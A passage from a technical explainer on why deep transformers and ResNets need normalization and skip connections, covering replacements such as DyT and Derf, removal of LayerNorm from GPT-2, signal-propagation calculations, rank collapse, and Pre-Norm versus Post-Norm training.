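They also measured the shift in a way more relevant to training, by comparing each layer's gradient before and after the update to the layers below it. Batch normalization did not reduce the difference and sometimes increased it. A 25-layer network without activation functions had almost no shift when trained without batch normalization. With batch normalization, the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, but the network still trained far better.

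This is strong evidence against the covariate shift explanation, but each normalization layer still rescaled the output of the noisy layer before it, so errors of scale could not build up through the network. That may be why the plain network could not tolerate the same noise.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and larger steps are safe. Early in training, batch normalization reduced how much the gradient changed along its own direction by a factor of close to 100. Other ways of rescaling the activations smoothed the loss and helped training about as much, although they shifted the distributions more than using no normalization did. The explanation fits these measurements and implies that a replacement for batch normalization must smooth the loss, but it doesn't indicate how to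 build one. De and Smith's 2020 explanation, that batch normalization keeps residual branches small relative to the skip connection, does lead directly to a replacement.

### Image networks without normalization

In 2019, Fixup removed the need for batch normalization by using carefully scaled starting weights and a few learned constants. In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues trained high-performing image networks without batch normalization, but they used more than initialization techniques. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method also normalized the weights (but not the activations) and used *adaptive gradient clipping*, which shrinks any gradient that is too large relative to the weights it would change, along with heavy data augmentation and regularization.

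The simpler methods did not carry over well to transformers. Zhu and colleagues trained a "Base"-size vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) on ImageNet. It reached 82.3% accuracy with LayerNorm, but only 77.2% with Fixup and 74.1% with De and Smith's multiplier. Both methods needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence. A third method, σReparam, reached 82.5%. Throughout training, it limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

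The comparison comes from people promoting a rival method, and they tuned only the learning rate. Still, the pattern makes sense, because Fixup and the multiplier mainly set the size of the branches at the start, which training can then change, while σReparam's control lasts until the end.

### Dynamic Tanh

The rival method is Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which replaces each normalization layer with a fixed type of curve:

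$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The layer applies this function to every number separately and computes no statistics. The scale $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. With $\alpha=0.5$, an input of 1 becomes 0.46, while inputs of 10 and 100 both become almost exactly 1.

Zhu and colleagues got the idea from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained networks. For a single token the plot is a straight line, because LayerNorm divides the whole vector by one number. But tokens with widely spread values have flatter lines, and together the lines form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points lay on the curve's nearly straight middle part. LayerNorm squeezed the rest, some with inputs beyond ±50, toward the others.

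They swapped the layers in a range of models, mostly without changing any other setting:

| Model | Measure | With normalization | With DyT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, Base | accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Image generator, DiT-XL | FID (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA, 70 billion weights | training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |
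| ResNet-50 | accuracy | 76.2% | 68.9% |

The language models needed more adjustment than the others. They trained poorly until Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the table of token vectors. The starting value of $\alpha$ also had to be tuned, using trial runs of 30 billion tokens each. The best values were 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-weight model, but 0.2 and 0.05 for the largest. Model width accounted for most of the difference. Replacing normalization, which adapts to its input, therefore adds a hyperparameter that somebody has to tune.

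All four LLaMA models were trained on 200 billion tokens, which is about 29 tokens per weight for the smallest model but only 3 for the largest. Researchers usually consider about 20 tokens per weight the best use of compute. The match at 70 billion weights is impressive, but it covers only the early part of a normal training run.

When tanh was removed from DyT, leaving only multiplication by $\alpha$, the vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged. In a second ablation, with tanh but no learned $\alpha$, it trained to 81.1%. During training, $\alpha$ closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. DyT therefore slowly learns a single factor for the whole layer that is roughly the one LayerNorm recalculates for every token.

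### Which curves work

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, studied which properties a function needs to replace normalization. They varied the function one property at a time in the same vision transformer.

An unbounded curve can work if it grows slowly enough. One that rises like $\ln(x^2+1)$ trained to 82.1% accuracy, but one that rises like $x^{2/3}$ failed, and so did a straight line. The straight line reached 82.2% when it was cut off at ±1. The curve must also respond to small inputs, since training failed when it was flat between −3 and 3, and it must stay roughly centered on zero, since training also failed when it was shifted by 2 in either direction. A curve that falls everywhere did as well as one that rises everywhere, while curves that rise and then fall still trained but lost one to two percentage points.

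They then compared 16 curves with these properties. The best was the error function erf, an S-shaped curve derived from the bell curve, and they called the resulting layer Derf:

$$\text{Derf}(x)=\gamma\,\text{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta$$

The vision transformer reached 82.8% accuracy with Derf, half a point more than with LayerNorm. Some of that advantage may come from choosing Derf as the best of 16 candidates on the same task. The gains on speech and DNA models are also small, but they are better evidence because those models weren't used in the search. On a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, Derf only matched LayerNorm, at a loss of 2.94.

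In every model Chen and colleagues tested, Derf fitted the training data slightly worse than normalization did, even where it did better on new data. They think Derf acts as a mild regularizer, making the training examples harder to memorize. If so, its advantage should shrink or reverse when there is too much data to memorize.

A similar curve may also work where DyT failed. Zaied (2026), in *Geometry, Not Statistics*, used

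$$\phi(x)=\frac{S\,x}{\sqrt{W^2+x^2}}$$

where each layer learns its own height $S$ and width $W$. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, replacing only the batch normalization gave 80.4% accuracy, against about 80.7% with it. (Replacing the activation functions as well raised the figure to 83.0%.) The curve even allowed training on one image at a time, which batch normalization handles badly.

### Removal after training

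A network might need normalization during training but not afterward. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of trained GPT-2 models with a constant. The standard deviation normally differs from token to token, and the constant is its average over many tokens. This change makes each LayerNorm a fixed linear operation. Their main aim was to make the inside of the model easier to analyze.

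Replacing all the LayerNorm layers at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and let the model train a little after each step, starting with the feed-forward blocks and ending with the final normalization before the output. They also added a penalty to the loss that pushed the vectors of different tokens toward the same spread. After 300 to 800 training steps, the smallest model, with 124 million weights, had a loss 0.067 higher than a copy given the same extra training with LayerNorm intact. For GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, the difference was 0.025. Longer training did not eliminate the difference.

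On a broader collection of text, however, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was nearly normal, so a handful of passages caused almost all of the increase. An average over tokens poorly represents the rare token with a far too large vector, which LayerNorm would have scaled down.

These results concern models that had already learned with normalization in place. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, moved the removal into the original training run. They blended the normalized signal with a fixed rescaling,

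$$g\,\frac{v}{\text{rms}(v)}\,\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,v\,\tilde{\gamma}$$

where $\text{rms}(v)$ is the root mean square. The gate $g$ stays at 1 during warmup and then falls smoothly to 0. At the end of warmup they set $c$ so that the two halves agree as closely as possible. In small models of 1 to 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, removing all the normalization inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%.

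### Why the last normalization layer is different

The normalization just before the output was harder to remove, and Kanavalau and colleagues can explain why. Let $h$ be the vector that enters this layer. Making $h$ longer doesn't change what comes out, so it can't change the loss, and the gradient has no component along $h$:

$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\cdot h=0$$

Without the layer, the length of $h$ sets the size of the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the right one leads by 2 to 0. Its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the vector doubles in length, the scores become 4 and 0, the probability rises to 0.98, and the loss drops to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about language. In general, if the right token has probability $p$ and leads the runner-up by a margin $m>0$, then

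$$-\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\cdot h\;\ge\;(1-p)\,m$$

The left side is positive, so gradient descent keeps lengthening $h$. In the experiments, the scores did grow rapidly once the final normalization was removed.

The derivation also suggests a substitute, which is a penalty on any departure of the length of $h$ from a fixed target. With it, the scores stopped running away and the models trained with no normalization left at the end, at a cost of 0.8 to 1.8% in loss. (One run of the 9-million-weight model had an unusually high loss, and they left it out of the average.)

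Kanavalau and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2. After they removed every LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 2.65 on the broad text collection, compared with 130 for Baroni and colleagues' version. The difference may come from the penalties. Baroni and colleagues pushed tokens toward the average spread of the current batch, which can drift, while Kanavalau and colleagues used a fixed target.

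### When a replacement does worse

Most of the early successes used one amount of data and one optimizer. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, varied the data and the size of the model. These are the validation losses, on text held back from training, for a GPT-2-style model with 64 million weights:

| Tokens of training text | LayerNorm | DyT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 9.38 | 6.82 |
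| 10 million | 4.26 | 4.51 |
| 50 million | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| 118 million | 3.63 | 4.31 |

DyT beats LayerNorm only in the first row, where training went through the same text about 160 times. The LayerNorm model memorized that text, reaching a training loss of 0.12, and its predictions on new text were barely better than random guessing, which would give a loss of 10.8. DyT made memorizing harder because about half of its activations were on the flat ends of the tanh curve, where different inputs give the same output. With 118 million tokens, there was much less to gain from limiting memorization, and DyT's loss was 10 to 28% higher at all five model sizes, the largest of which had 3.78 billion weights. This fits the view that the curve acts as a regularizer. Adding strong dropout, a standard regularizer that switches off random activations during training, to the LayerNorm model raised its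 loss with 118 million tokens to about DyT's level.

Verma's results seem to contradict the LLaMA results, but the runs were short, with fewer than two tokens per weight, and the starting value of $\alpha$ probably accounts for some of the penalty. The penalty shrank steadily as Verma raised that value, and Zhu and colleagues had found that narrow language models do best with a high one. The type of feed-forward block also mattered. In a LLaMA-style version of the small model, two of six DyT runs failed to train, but the problem went away when Verma replaced the SwiGLU block, which multiplies two signals, with one that uses GELU.

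The optimizer can also decide whether a replacement works. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained language models with a billion weights for 1,000 steps, three times for each combination of layer and optimizer, and got these average validation losses:

| | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| Derf, with $\alpha$ starting at 0.3 | 4.25 | 3.51 |

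RMSNorm was best with both AdamW and Muon. Its replacements, DyT and Derf, were equally good with AdamW. With Muon, Derf was far behind at its usual starting value of 0.5 but slightly ahead of DyT at a lower value.

Derf's gap to RMSNorm under Muon seems to come from the size of the weights. At the learning rates Abouzeid used, Muon made the weights grow about twice as large as AdamW did. In the last layer, this pushed 83% of Derf's outputs onto the flat ends of its curve, compared with 10% under AdamW. RMSNorm divides each vector by its size, so the growth didn't harm it. In a single run with half the learning rate, Derf's gap under Muon fell from 0.95 to 0.28. Anyone relying on a short trial could miss the problem, because nothing crashed and the gap after 100 steps was only 0.13.

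Tuning may again explain some of the gap between DyT and RMSNorm. Abouzeid started $\alpha$ at 0.5 in attention blocks and 0.3 in feed-forward blocks, while Zhu and colleagues found that 1.0 and 0.5 worked best for a model of that width. The replacements also seem less robust in deep networks. Alekseev (2026) calculated in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* that gradients grow faster with depth under DyT and Derf than under LayerNorm. In tests on vision transformers, Derf was more sensitive to depth and starting weights, and a smaller $\alpha$ helped.

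### What the successful removals have in common

Every experiment that successfully removed normalization kept some control over the size of the signal. Fixup and the multiplier from De and Smith make the residual branches small at the start, while normalizer-free networks and σReparam also constrain the weights or their updates during training. DyT, Derf and Zaied's curve limit each activation directly. The altered GPT-2 models use constants matched to the signal sizes they had learned under normalization, plus a penalty that keeps those sizes from drifting. The most direct evidence that this control matters comes from Chen and colleagues, who found a limit on how fast the curve can grow before training fails.

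Several parts of normalization that once looked important have turned out to be replaceable. RMSNorm works without subtracting the mean, and DyT works without computing any statistics. σReparam matched LayerNorm without squeezing activations, and the fixed linear layers in GPT-2 nearly did too. Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that normalization is indispensable because it squeezes extreme values therefore can't be a complete explanation.

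Removing normalization successfully doesn't by itself show which of its functions mattered, because the networks that still trained also shared skip connections, warmup and much else. Experiments that disable only the suspected function are more informative. De and Smith did this by moving batch normalization onto the skip path, and Zhu and colleagues did it by taking tanh out of DyT. Failures are also ambiguous, because several of the replacements here worked once they had a better $\alpha$ or a lower learning rate, and no finite search can rule out that the rest would work with another setting.

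There is also much less evidence for larger models. Among language models trained from scratch without normalization, only Zhu and colleagues' runs reach 70 billion weights. Derf matched LayerNorm at 124 million weights but lost to RMSNorm at a billion, after a very short run. Removing normalization during the original training run has worked in models of up to 30 million weights, and removing it from finished models has worked up to 1.5 billion.

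Some explanations of normalization hold up better than others in these experiments. Internal covariate shift fails because it implied that a network with the shift put back would train badly, which did not happen. De and Smith's explanation led to a replacement that worked in image networks with skip connections but lost eight points in a vision transformer. The idea of a bounded curve led to DyT, but nobody predicted that DyT would fail in ResNet-50, and Zhu and colleagues could only suggest afterward that the number of normalization layers might be the cause. Kanavalau and colleagues' explanation comes closest to succeeding fully. Their derivation has no adjustable constants and explains why the final normalization layer is hard to remove. The substitute it led to worked, though only in small models and fine-tuned GPT-2s. For the layers inside the blocks, researchers can say roughly what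 a replacement has to do, but they found Derf by searching through candidates and still find $\alpha$ by trial runs.

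## Why deep networks have skip connections and normalization: the mathematics of signals through many layers

Every network that trained without normalization controlled the size of its signal in some other way. A short calculation shows why this control is needed and how quickly the signal becomes too large or too small in a deep network without it.

### The size of a signal after 48 layers

Let $q$ be the mean square of the numbers in a vector. In a plain network, without skip connections or normalization, each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. Assume that the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, that there are no biases, and that the layers are equally wide and wide enough for averages to be reliable. Each number that comes out of the matrix is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the *fan-in*. The weights have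 random signs, so the cross terms cancel on average and the sum has a mean square of $n\sigma_w^2q$. About half of the sums are negative, and ReLU replaces those with zero, which leaves half of the mean square:

$$q_{\ell+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma_w^2\,q_\ell$$

With a weight variance of $1/n$, the matrix preserves $q$ but ReLU halves it at every layer, so after 48 layers only $2^{-48}$ of it, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, is left. The gradient travels back through the same matrices and the same zeroed positions, so it shrinks about as much, and the early layers hardly learn. Doubling the variance to $2/n$ exactly offsets this halving. Kaiming He and colleagues published this rule in 2015, and it is still a common way to initialize ReLU networks. But if the variance is 10% above $2/n$, $q$ grows 97-fold over 48 layers. The rule also sets only the initial weights, so nothing keeps them at the right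 size once training starts to change them.

Skip connections turn the shrinking into growth. Suppose each branch returns a vector as large as its input and uncorrelated with it. The cross term between $x$ and $f(x)$ then averages to zero, so the two mean squares add and $q$ doubles at every block. After 48 blocks, $q$ has grown by a factor of $2^{48}$, about 3 × 10¹⁴. A transformer layer has two branches, so for a 48-layer transformer that factor would be squared. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) also has a lemma showing that, in transformer blocks without normalization, there is exponential shrinking without skip connections and exponential growth with them.

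The effects of two remedies are easy to calculate. Multiplying every branch by $1/\sqrt{48}$ makes each block increase the mean square by only 1/48 of its current value. Normalizing the input of every branch, as Pre-LN does, makes each branch add a fixed amount, here 1, to the mean square, however large it already is.

| 48 blocks, starting from $q=1$ | Effect of each block | Final mean square |
| --- | --- | --- |
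| Plain, weight variance $1/n$ | × 1/2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Plain, weight variance $2/n$ | × 1 | 1 |
| Skip connections only | × 2 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Skip connections, branches × $1/\sqrt{48}$ | × (1 + 1/48) | 2.7 |
| Skip connections, normalized branch inputs | + 1 | 49 |

These figures closely match measurements of real networks at initialization. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) built a network of 384 blocks in which every branch adds a vector of unit size. The calculation gives a root mean square of $\sqrt{385}$, or 19.6, after the last block, and Everett measured 19.7.

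The assumption most likely to fail during training is that the branches are uncorrelated with the signal they join. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, write the growth of the root mean square $s$ without that assumption:

$$s_{\ell+1}^2=s_\ell^2\,(1+a_\ell^2+2a_\ell c_\ell)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the size of the branch relative to the signal, and $c_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Setting $c_\ell=0$ gives the calculation above. If every branch pointed exactly along the signal, the mean square would grow to about 420,000 with a scaling factor of $1/\sqrt{48}$, and holding it to about 7 would require a factor of 1/48.

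That difference helps explain a puzzling result in Dherin and Munn's *On residual network depth* (2025). They expand a stack of $n$ blocks like a product of brackets. At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, so the output is a sum over $2^n$ paths. They identify this rapid growth in the number of paths as the reason deep networks have needed normalization, and propose multiplying each branch by $1/n$, which turns the growing sums into averages. In their tests this trained networks thousands of layers deep without normalization, but $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave higher accuracy. Averaging is the right correction if the paths point the same way, but at initialization they point in unrelated directions, and a factor of $1/n$ shrinks the branches too much. With 48 blocks, the branches together add only about 2% to the signal's mean square, so they have little effect on the output.

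### Losing directions

A signal can keep the right size and still lose most of what it carries. To see this, consider the *Jacobian* of a network, the matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. The chain rule makes it a product with one factor per layer, and each factor stretches some directions more than others. The amounts of stretching are the *singular values* $\sigma_k$ of the matrix. Everett counts how many directions matter with the *effective rank*:

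$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If all singular values are equal, the effective rank is the full width of the network. If one dominates, it is close to 1.

A layer that stretches one of its two directions twice as much as the other has an effective rank of 1.89. Ten such layers in a row, all stretching the same direction more, stretch it 1,024 times as much as the other, and the effective rank of their product is 1.01. In a random network, the most stretched directions of successive layers don't line up this well, so effective rank falls more slowly, but the decline still compounds. ReLU makes the decline worse by setting about half of the positions to zero. Larger starting weights don't help, because they multiply all the singular values by the same factor.

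Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same matrices in reverse order. When their product has a low effective rank, the early layers can receive corrections in only a few directions, whatever the error at the output.

A plain network can avoid this only if every layer stretches all directions by nearly the same amount, a condition called *dynamical isometry*. It requires weight matrices that act like rotations and an activation function whose slope is close to 1 or −1 almost everywhere. ReLU doesn't meet the slope requirement because its slope is zero for half of its inputs. Nearly linear functions meet it, but they provide little of the benefit of an activation function.

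### How attention makes tokens alike

Attention loses rank in a different sense. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over other tokens, and if the weights are nearly equal, every token gets nearly the same average. The matrix of token vectors then has nearly identical rows, so it is close to rank one. Yihe Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a network made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens vanish doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that each further layer multiplies the number of decimal places to which the tokens agree. Skip connections can counteract this, while feed-forward blocks only slow it down.

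Sharper attention seems like an obvious cure, but it has its own problem. In Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, the attention scores at initialization behave like the random energies in a model from statistical physics, which makes the behavior for very long texts exactly solvable. Everything depends on the standard deviation of the scores. For normalized tokens with nothing in common, and a text of $T$ tokens, the critical value is

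$$\sqrt{2\ln T}$$

which is about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Below it, attention is nearly uniform and the tokens collapse together. Above it, each token attends to a handful of others that the random starting weights happened to favor, and training becomes unstable. This is *entropy collapse*, and skip connections do not prevent it. So the workable choice is small query and key weights together with skip connections strong enough for the depth. In real texts the change is gradual and starts at about half the critical value.

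Small weights also cause a problem that skip connections solve. In the nearly uniform regime, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish at the start of training. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the token vectors still receive a gradient through the skip connections, and that the first updates break the symmetry that made the query and key gradients vanish.

### What skip connections do to rank

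Everett explains each part of the feed-forward block as a way to prevent loss of rank, starting with the skip connection. A block with a skip connection has the Jacobian $I+\beta J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the branch, $\beta$ is a multiplier on the branch, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. The identity leaves every direction unchanged, so adding it restores directions that the branch lost.

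An experiment by Everett shows this in an untrained network of 48 feed-forward blocks, with a skip connection around every fourth block instead of every one. The effective rank fell through the blocks without a skip connection, jumped at the next block that had one, and fell again, in a sawtooth pattern. When the network had no skip connections, the effective rank collapsed.

Skip connections still do not guarantee a healthy gradient, though people sometimes claim they do. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example in which the signal is a single number and the branches alternately subtract and add a fixed fraction of it. If the fraction is a half, the blocks multiply the signal by 0.5 and 1.5 in turn, or 0.75 per pair. Every block has a perfect skip connection, but the branches together cancel most of what the skip connections carry,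 and over 48 blocks the gradient falls to about a thousandth of its original size.

How much rank survives depends on the size of the branch relative to the skip connection. If the branch has $M$ weight matrices, each starting at $\alpha$ times its usual size, this ratio is proportional to $\beta\alpha^M$. Doubling the starting weights of a two-matrix branch therefore has the same effect as multiplying the branch by four. Consistent with this, Everett's measurements of rank fall on one curve when plotted against $\beta\alpha^M$.

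A smaller ratio always preserves more rank, which raises the question of why anyone would want a large one. The answer is in the expansion for two blocks:

$$(I+\beta J_2)(I+\beta J_1)=I+\beta(J_1+J_2)+\beta^2J_2J_1$$

The last term describes the second block acting on the first block's output, and it shrinks fastest as $\beta$ falls. Without it, each block's contribution doesn't depend on the others, so the network acts like an *ensemble*, a sum of shallow networks. In Everett's 48-block network with $\beta=1$, the largest contribution to the Jacobian came from paths through three branches. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{48}$, it came from the path that skips every branch, so depth is safe but does less for the network.

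It is less certain that this hurts a trained network. The expansion measures the size of each contribution to the gradient, and Everett notes that a small contribution can still have a large effect on what a network learns. Neighboring layers could also learn to cooperate in short chains that later join up.

### Where the normalization goes

Pre-LN and Post-LN have the more general names Pre-Norm and Post-Norm when the layer may be RMSNorm or another kind. Both keep the signal at a manageable size, but they have opposite effects on the branch-to-skip ratio. In Pre-Norm, each branch adds a vector of fixed size to a total that keeps growing, so later branches matter less and less. With ReLU and standard starting weights the ratio is

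$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\ell-1)/2}}$$

at block $\ell$, up to a constant factor, and by block 48 it has dropped from 1 to 0.2. Post-Norm rescales the total to unit size after every block, so the ratio never drops.

Everett found that the placement of normalization determines what happens to the rank. In Pre-Norm networks, the rank levels off at a moderate value as depth grows, because the later blocks are close to the identity and barely reduce it. In Post-Norm networks, normalization controls the size of the signal, but every block keeps removing directions, so the rank collapses as fast as in a network with skip connections and no normalization.

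The projection in a normalization layer's gradient does not explain the collapse. This projection deletes the component of the gradient that points along the layer's own input. In Post-Norm the gradient cannot go around it, so one might expect the gradient to lose a direction at every block. Everett tested this by treating the scale in the normalization as a constant during backpropagation, which removes the projection but leaves the forward pass identical. The rank still collapsed, with a difference of at most 0.4% of the full rank. Like De and Smith's experiment with batch normalization on the skip path, this test separates an ingredient from one of its functions.

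The drawback of Pre-Norm is that its deep layers do little. Other researchers have found that deleting individual deep layers from trained Pre-Norm language models hardly hurts performance. Everett attributes both this waste and Pre-Norm's safety to the same cause.

### How Post-Norm training gets stuck

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows the failure into training in transformers that predict the next token. At the start of training, attention roughly averages all the tokens so far, which makes the token vectors more alike at every layer. When Wang and colleagues subtracted this averaging part from the untrained network, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. How quickly the tokens become alike depends on how much attention adds relative to the signal it joins. That relative amount stays constant in Post-Norm and falls roughly as $1/\ell$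 in Pre-Norm. It is a ratio of squares, so its decline matches the $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ decline in Everett's ratio. The same dilution therefore explains what happens to directions within a vector in Everett's account and to differences between tokens in Wang and colleagues' account.

In a collapsing Post-Norm network, the gradient that could in principle pull the tokens apart again shrinks as it passes back through the layers. The vectors entering each normalization layer grow, and normalization divides the gradient by their size. Because normalization acts on the skip path as well as the branch, it shrinks the whole gradient. If each of 96 blocks shrinks the gradient by 10%, the first block receives 0.004% of it. In Pre-Norm, only the part of the gradient that goes through the branch shrinks.

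Wang and colleagues observed this in a 48-layer model with about 180 million weights. It trained without trouble for 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644, and within ten steps the gradients of the early layers fell by orders of magnitude. In later runs that collapsed, the loss settled near the value a model gets by ignoring the context and predicting each token according to how common it is, which is the best a network can do if it gives every position the same vector.

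Emadi saw similar symptoms when training models with 774 million weights. Over the first 2,000 updates, three Pre-LN runs with different random seeds all reached a loss of about 4.51. One Post-LN run reached 4.98, while the other two stalled near 7.67 with attention still almost uniform. In those two, the gradients in the first 34 layers were thousands of times smaller than in the last layer. Emadi did not measure how alike the tokens were, so this may not be the same failure.

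### Why the block has two matrices and a wide middle

The usual reason given for the feed-forward block's second matrix is that it adds capacity. Everett derives another from the fact that ReLU never outputs a negative number. If every branch ended with ReLU, each would add a positive average in every position. These averages would add up along one direction, in proportion to depth, until all inputs had nearly the same representation.

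The derivation gives an exact figure for how strongly the average outputs of any two such branches should correlate, once this direction dominates:

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)^2]}=\frac{1}{\pi}\approx0.318$$

where $z$ follows a standard bell curve. Everett measured 0.320. With a second matrix after the activation, which turns each layer's average in a different random direction, the correlation was 0.002. There is no constant to adjust here, and the same formula predicts 0.187 for another activation function, GELU, where the measured figure was 0.188.

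The middle of the block is usually about four times as wide as the rest of the network. ReLU switches off about half of the $m$ hidden units for any given input, so $m/2$ are left to carry $d$ directions, and they can do it only if

$$\frac{m}{2}\ge d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{m}{d}\ge2$$

At an expansion of exactly 2, the block preserves every direction but shrinks some almost to zero. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, describes how uneven the stretching is. For the surviving half of the first matrix, the largest singular value is about 5.8 times the smallest at an expansion of 4, and 3 times at an expansion of 8. The theory therefore explains why an expansion of 1 or 2 is poor and why returns diminish beyond that. It does not single out 4, and that choice must also depend on the compute and memory that extra weights need. The theory also does not cover gated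 blocks such as SwiGLU, which many current language models use.

### Whether low rank stops a network from training

Everett tested the theory on CIFAR-10, using networks of 12 to 384 blocks with a range of initial weight sizes, and recorded the best accuracy across a set of learning rates. Pre-Norm networks kept at least 20% of their rank and trained in every case. Post-Norm networks also trained when they kept their rank, but when it fell to 1–2% of the width, accuracy dropped toward the 10% expected from guessing. At the standard initial weight size, this happened between 96 and 384 blocks. By 96 blocks, Post-Norm networks were already much more sensitive to the learning rate. The highest rate that worked for them was 0.0001, while Pre-Norm networks still trained at 0.01, the highest rate Everett tried.

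One can compute the rank before training begins, so this is a respectable result on the failure test. But a shallow network can handle CIFAR-10, and the grid shows only whether a deep one trains at all. The rank and the branch-to-skip ratio also vary together across the grid, so low rank might be a symptom of something else that stops training.

The experiment with one matrix per branch gives some reason for doubt. The representation of the data collapsed at initialization to an effective rank of about two, out of 256, yet with Pre-Norm these networks trained to within a percentage point of the two-matrix networks at every depth up to 1,000. Without normalization they failed at about half the depth, around 50 blocks against 100, but their signal also grew twice as fast, which is enough to explain the earlier failure. These results do not contradict the CIFAR-10 grid, which tracks the Jacobian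 rather than the representation. They show that a large loss of rank can be harmless, at least on an easy task. Judged by the removal test, the derivation correctly describes what the second matrix does but has not shown that a network needs that effect.

Giorlandino and Goldt's theory did well on a similar test. It maps which combinations of query and key weights and skip-connection strength should let a 60-layer transformer train. The researchers trained that model on children's stories from two starting points in each region of the map, and the runs that started in the rank-collapse and entropy-collapse regions failed. The theory also suggests that subtracting the average value vector from the output of attention would prevent rank collapse. In preliminary 30-layer experiments, this worked in settings where ordinary attention failed.

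All these predictions are based on the untrained network, which limits their accuracy. Wang and colleagues' two runs started from the same kind of initialization and differed in learning rate, yet one trained and the other collapsed. Emadi's Post-LN runs differed only in their random seed. A theory of initialization can identify a network at risk, but in cases like these it cannot predict which run will fail. Wang and colleagues' account of training explains why a collapsed network stays collapsed, but not yet what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

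Everett's analysis is also limited to feed-forward blocks without attention, mostly with random inputs. Everett tested one of its main assumptions, that the Jacobians of different branches are unrelated, on two GPT-2 models. It held at initialization, but after training the branches were moderately aligned. Their sum was 1.8 times as large as for unrelated branches in one model and 2.2 times as large in the other. Full alignment would have made it 3.3 and 4.6 times as large, respectively.

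### Networks without skip connections

If skip connections matter because they preserve size and rank, a network should be able to do without them when something else preserves both. In theory, layers that stay close to an isometry would do this. Replacing skip connections with such layers is a demanding version of the removal test because the substitute is specified in advance, and several groups have tried it.

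In their 2021 work on Deep Kernel Shaping, James Martens and colleagues calculated how the similarity between two inputs changes from layer to layer in an untrained network, then adjusted the activation functions and starting weights to control that change. Image networks with neither skip connections nor normalization then trained about as fast as standard ones, but only with K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the curvature of the loss. In 2023, Bobby He and colleagues extended the idea to transformers by modifying attention so that the representations of different tokens would not become nearly identical before training. Their models needed about five times as many training steps to match ordinary transformers.

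In 2026, Yiping Ji, Martens and others trained such transformers as efficiently as ordinary ones by initializing attention carefully, but their method works less well beyond 12 layers. In work on quantization the same year, Ji and colleagues reached 24 layers while keeping normalization. They initialized the weight matrices as scaled rotations and gave queries and keys nearly the same matrix, so that each token tends to match itself best and the tokens stay distinct. They also made attention less sharp in deeper layers. Training with AdamW became harder as depth increased, so they used KL Shampoo, an optimizer that transforms each weight matrix's gradient as a whole and, in their analysis, keeps the weights closer to rotations.

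This network averaged 43.5% across eight question-answering benchmarks, against 45.2% for a model with skip connections and the same optimizer. It trained at 1.7 steps per second, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary model with AdamW. Most of that slowdown comes from the optimizer, since the network without skip connections trained at 4.6 steps per second with Muon, though with a higher final loss.

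Removing the skip connections also made the model easier to store in low precision, because skip connections let a few extremely large activations build up. When Ji and colleagues rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits, the network without skip connections scored 42.9% and the network with them scored 40.2%.

The removal test therefore shows that skip connections can be replaced, and that the replacements are the kind that theory predicted. Replacing them takes several changes, though, including some to seemingly unrelated parts of the recipe, such as the optimizer. A skip connection requires only one addition per block and works with almost any initialization and optimizer, which is a good reason to keep it even if no network strictly needs it.

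### Why large models leave their branches unscaled

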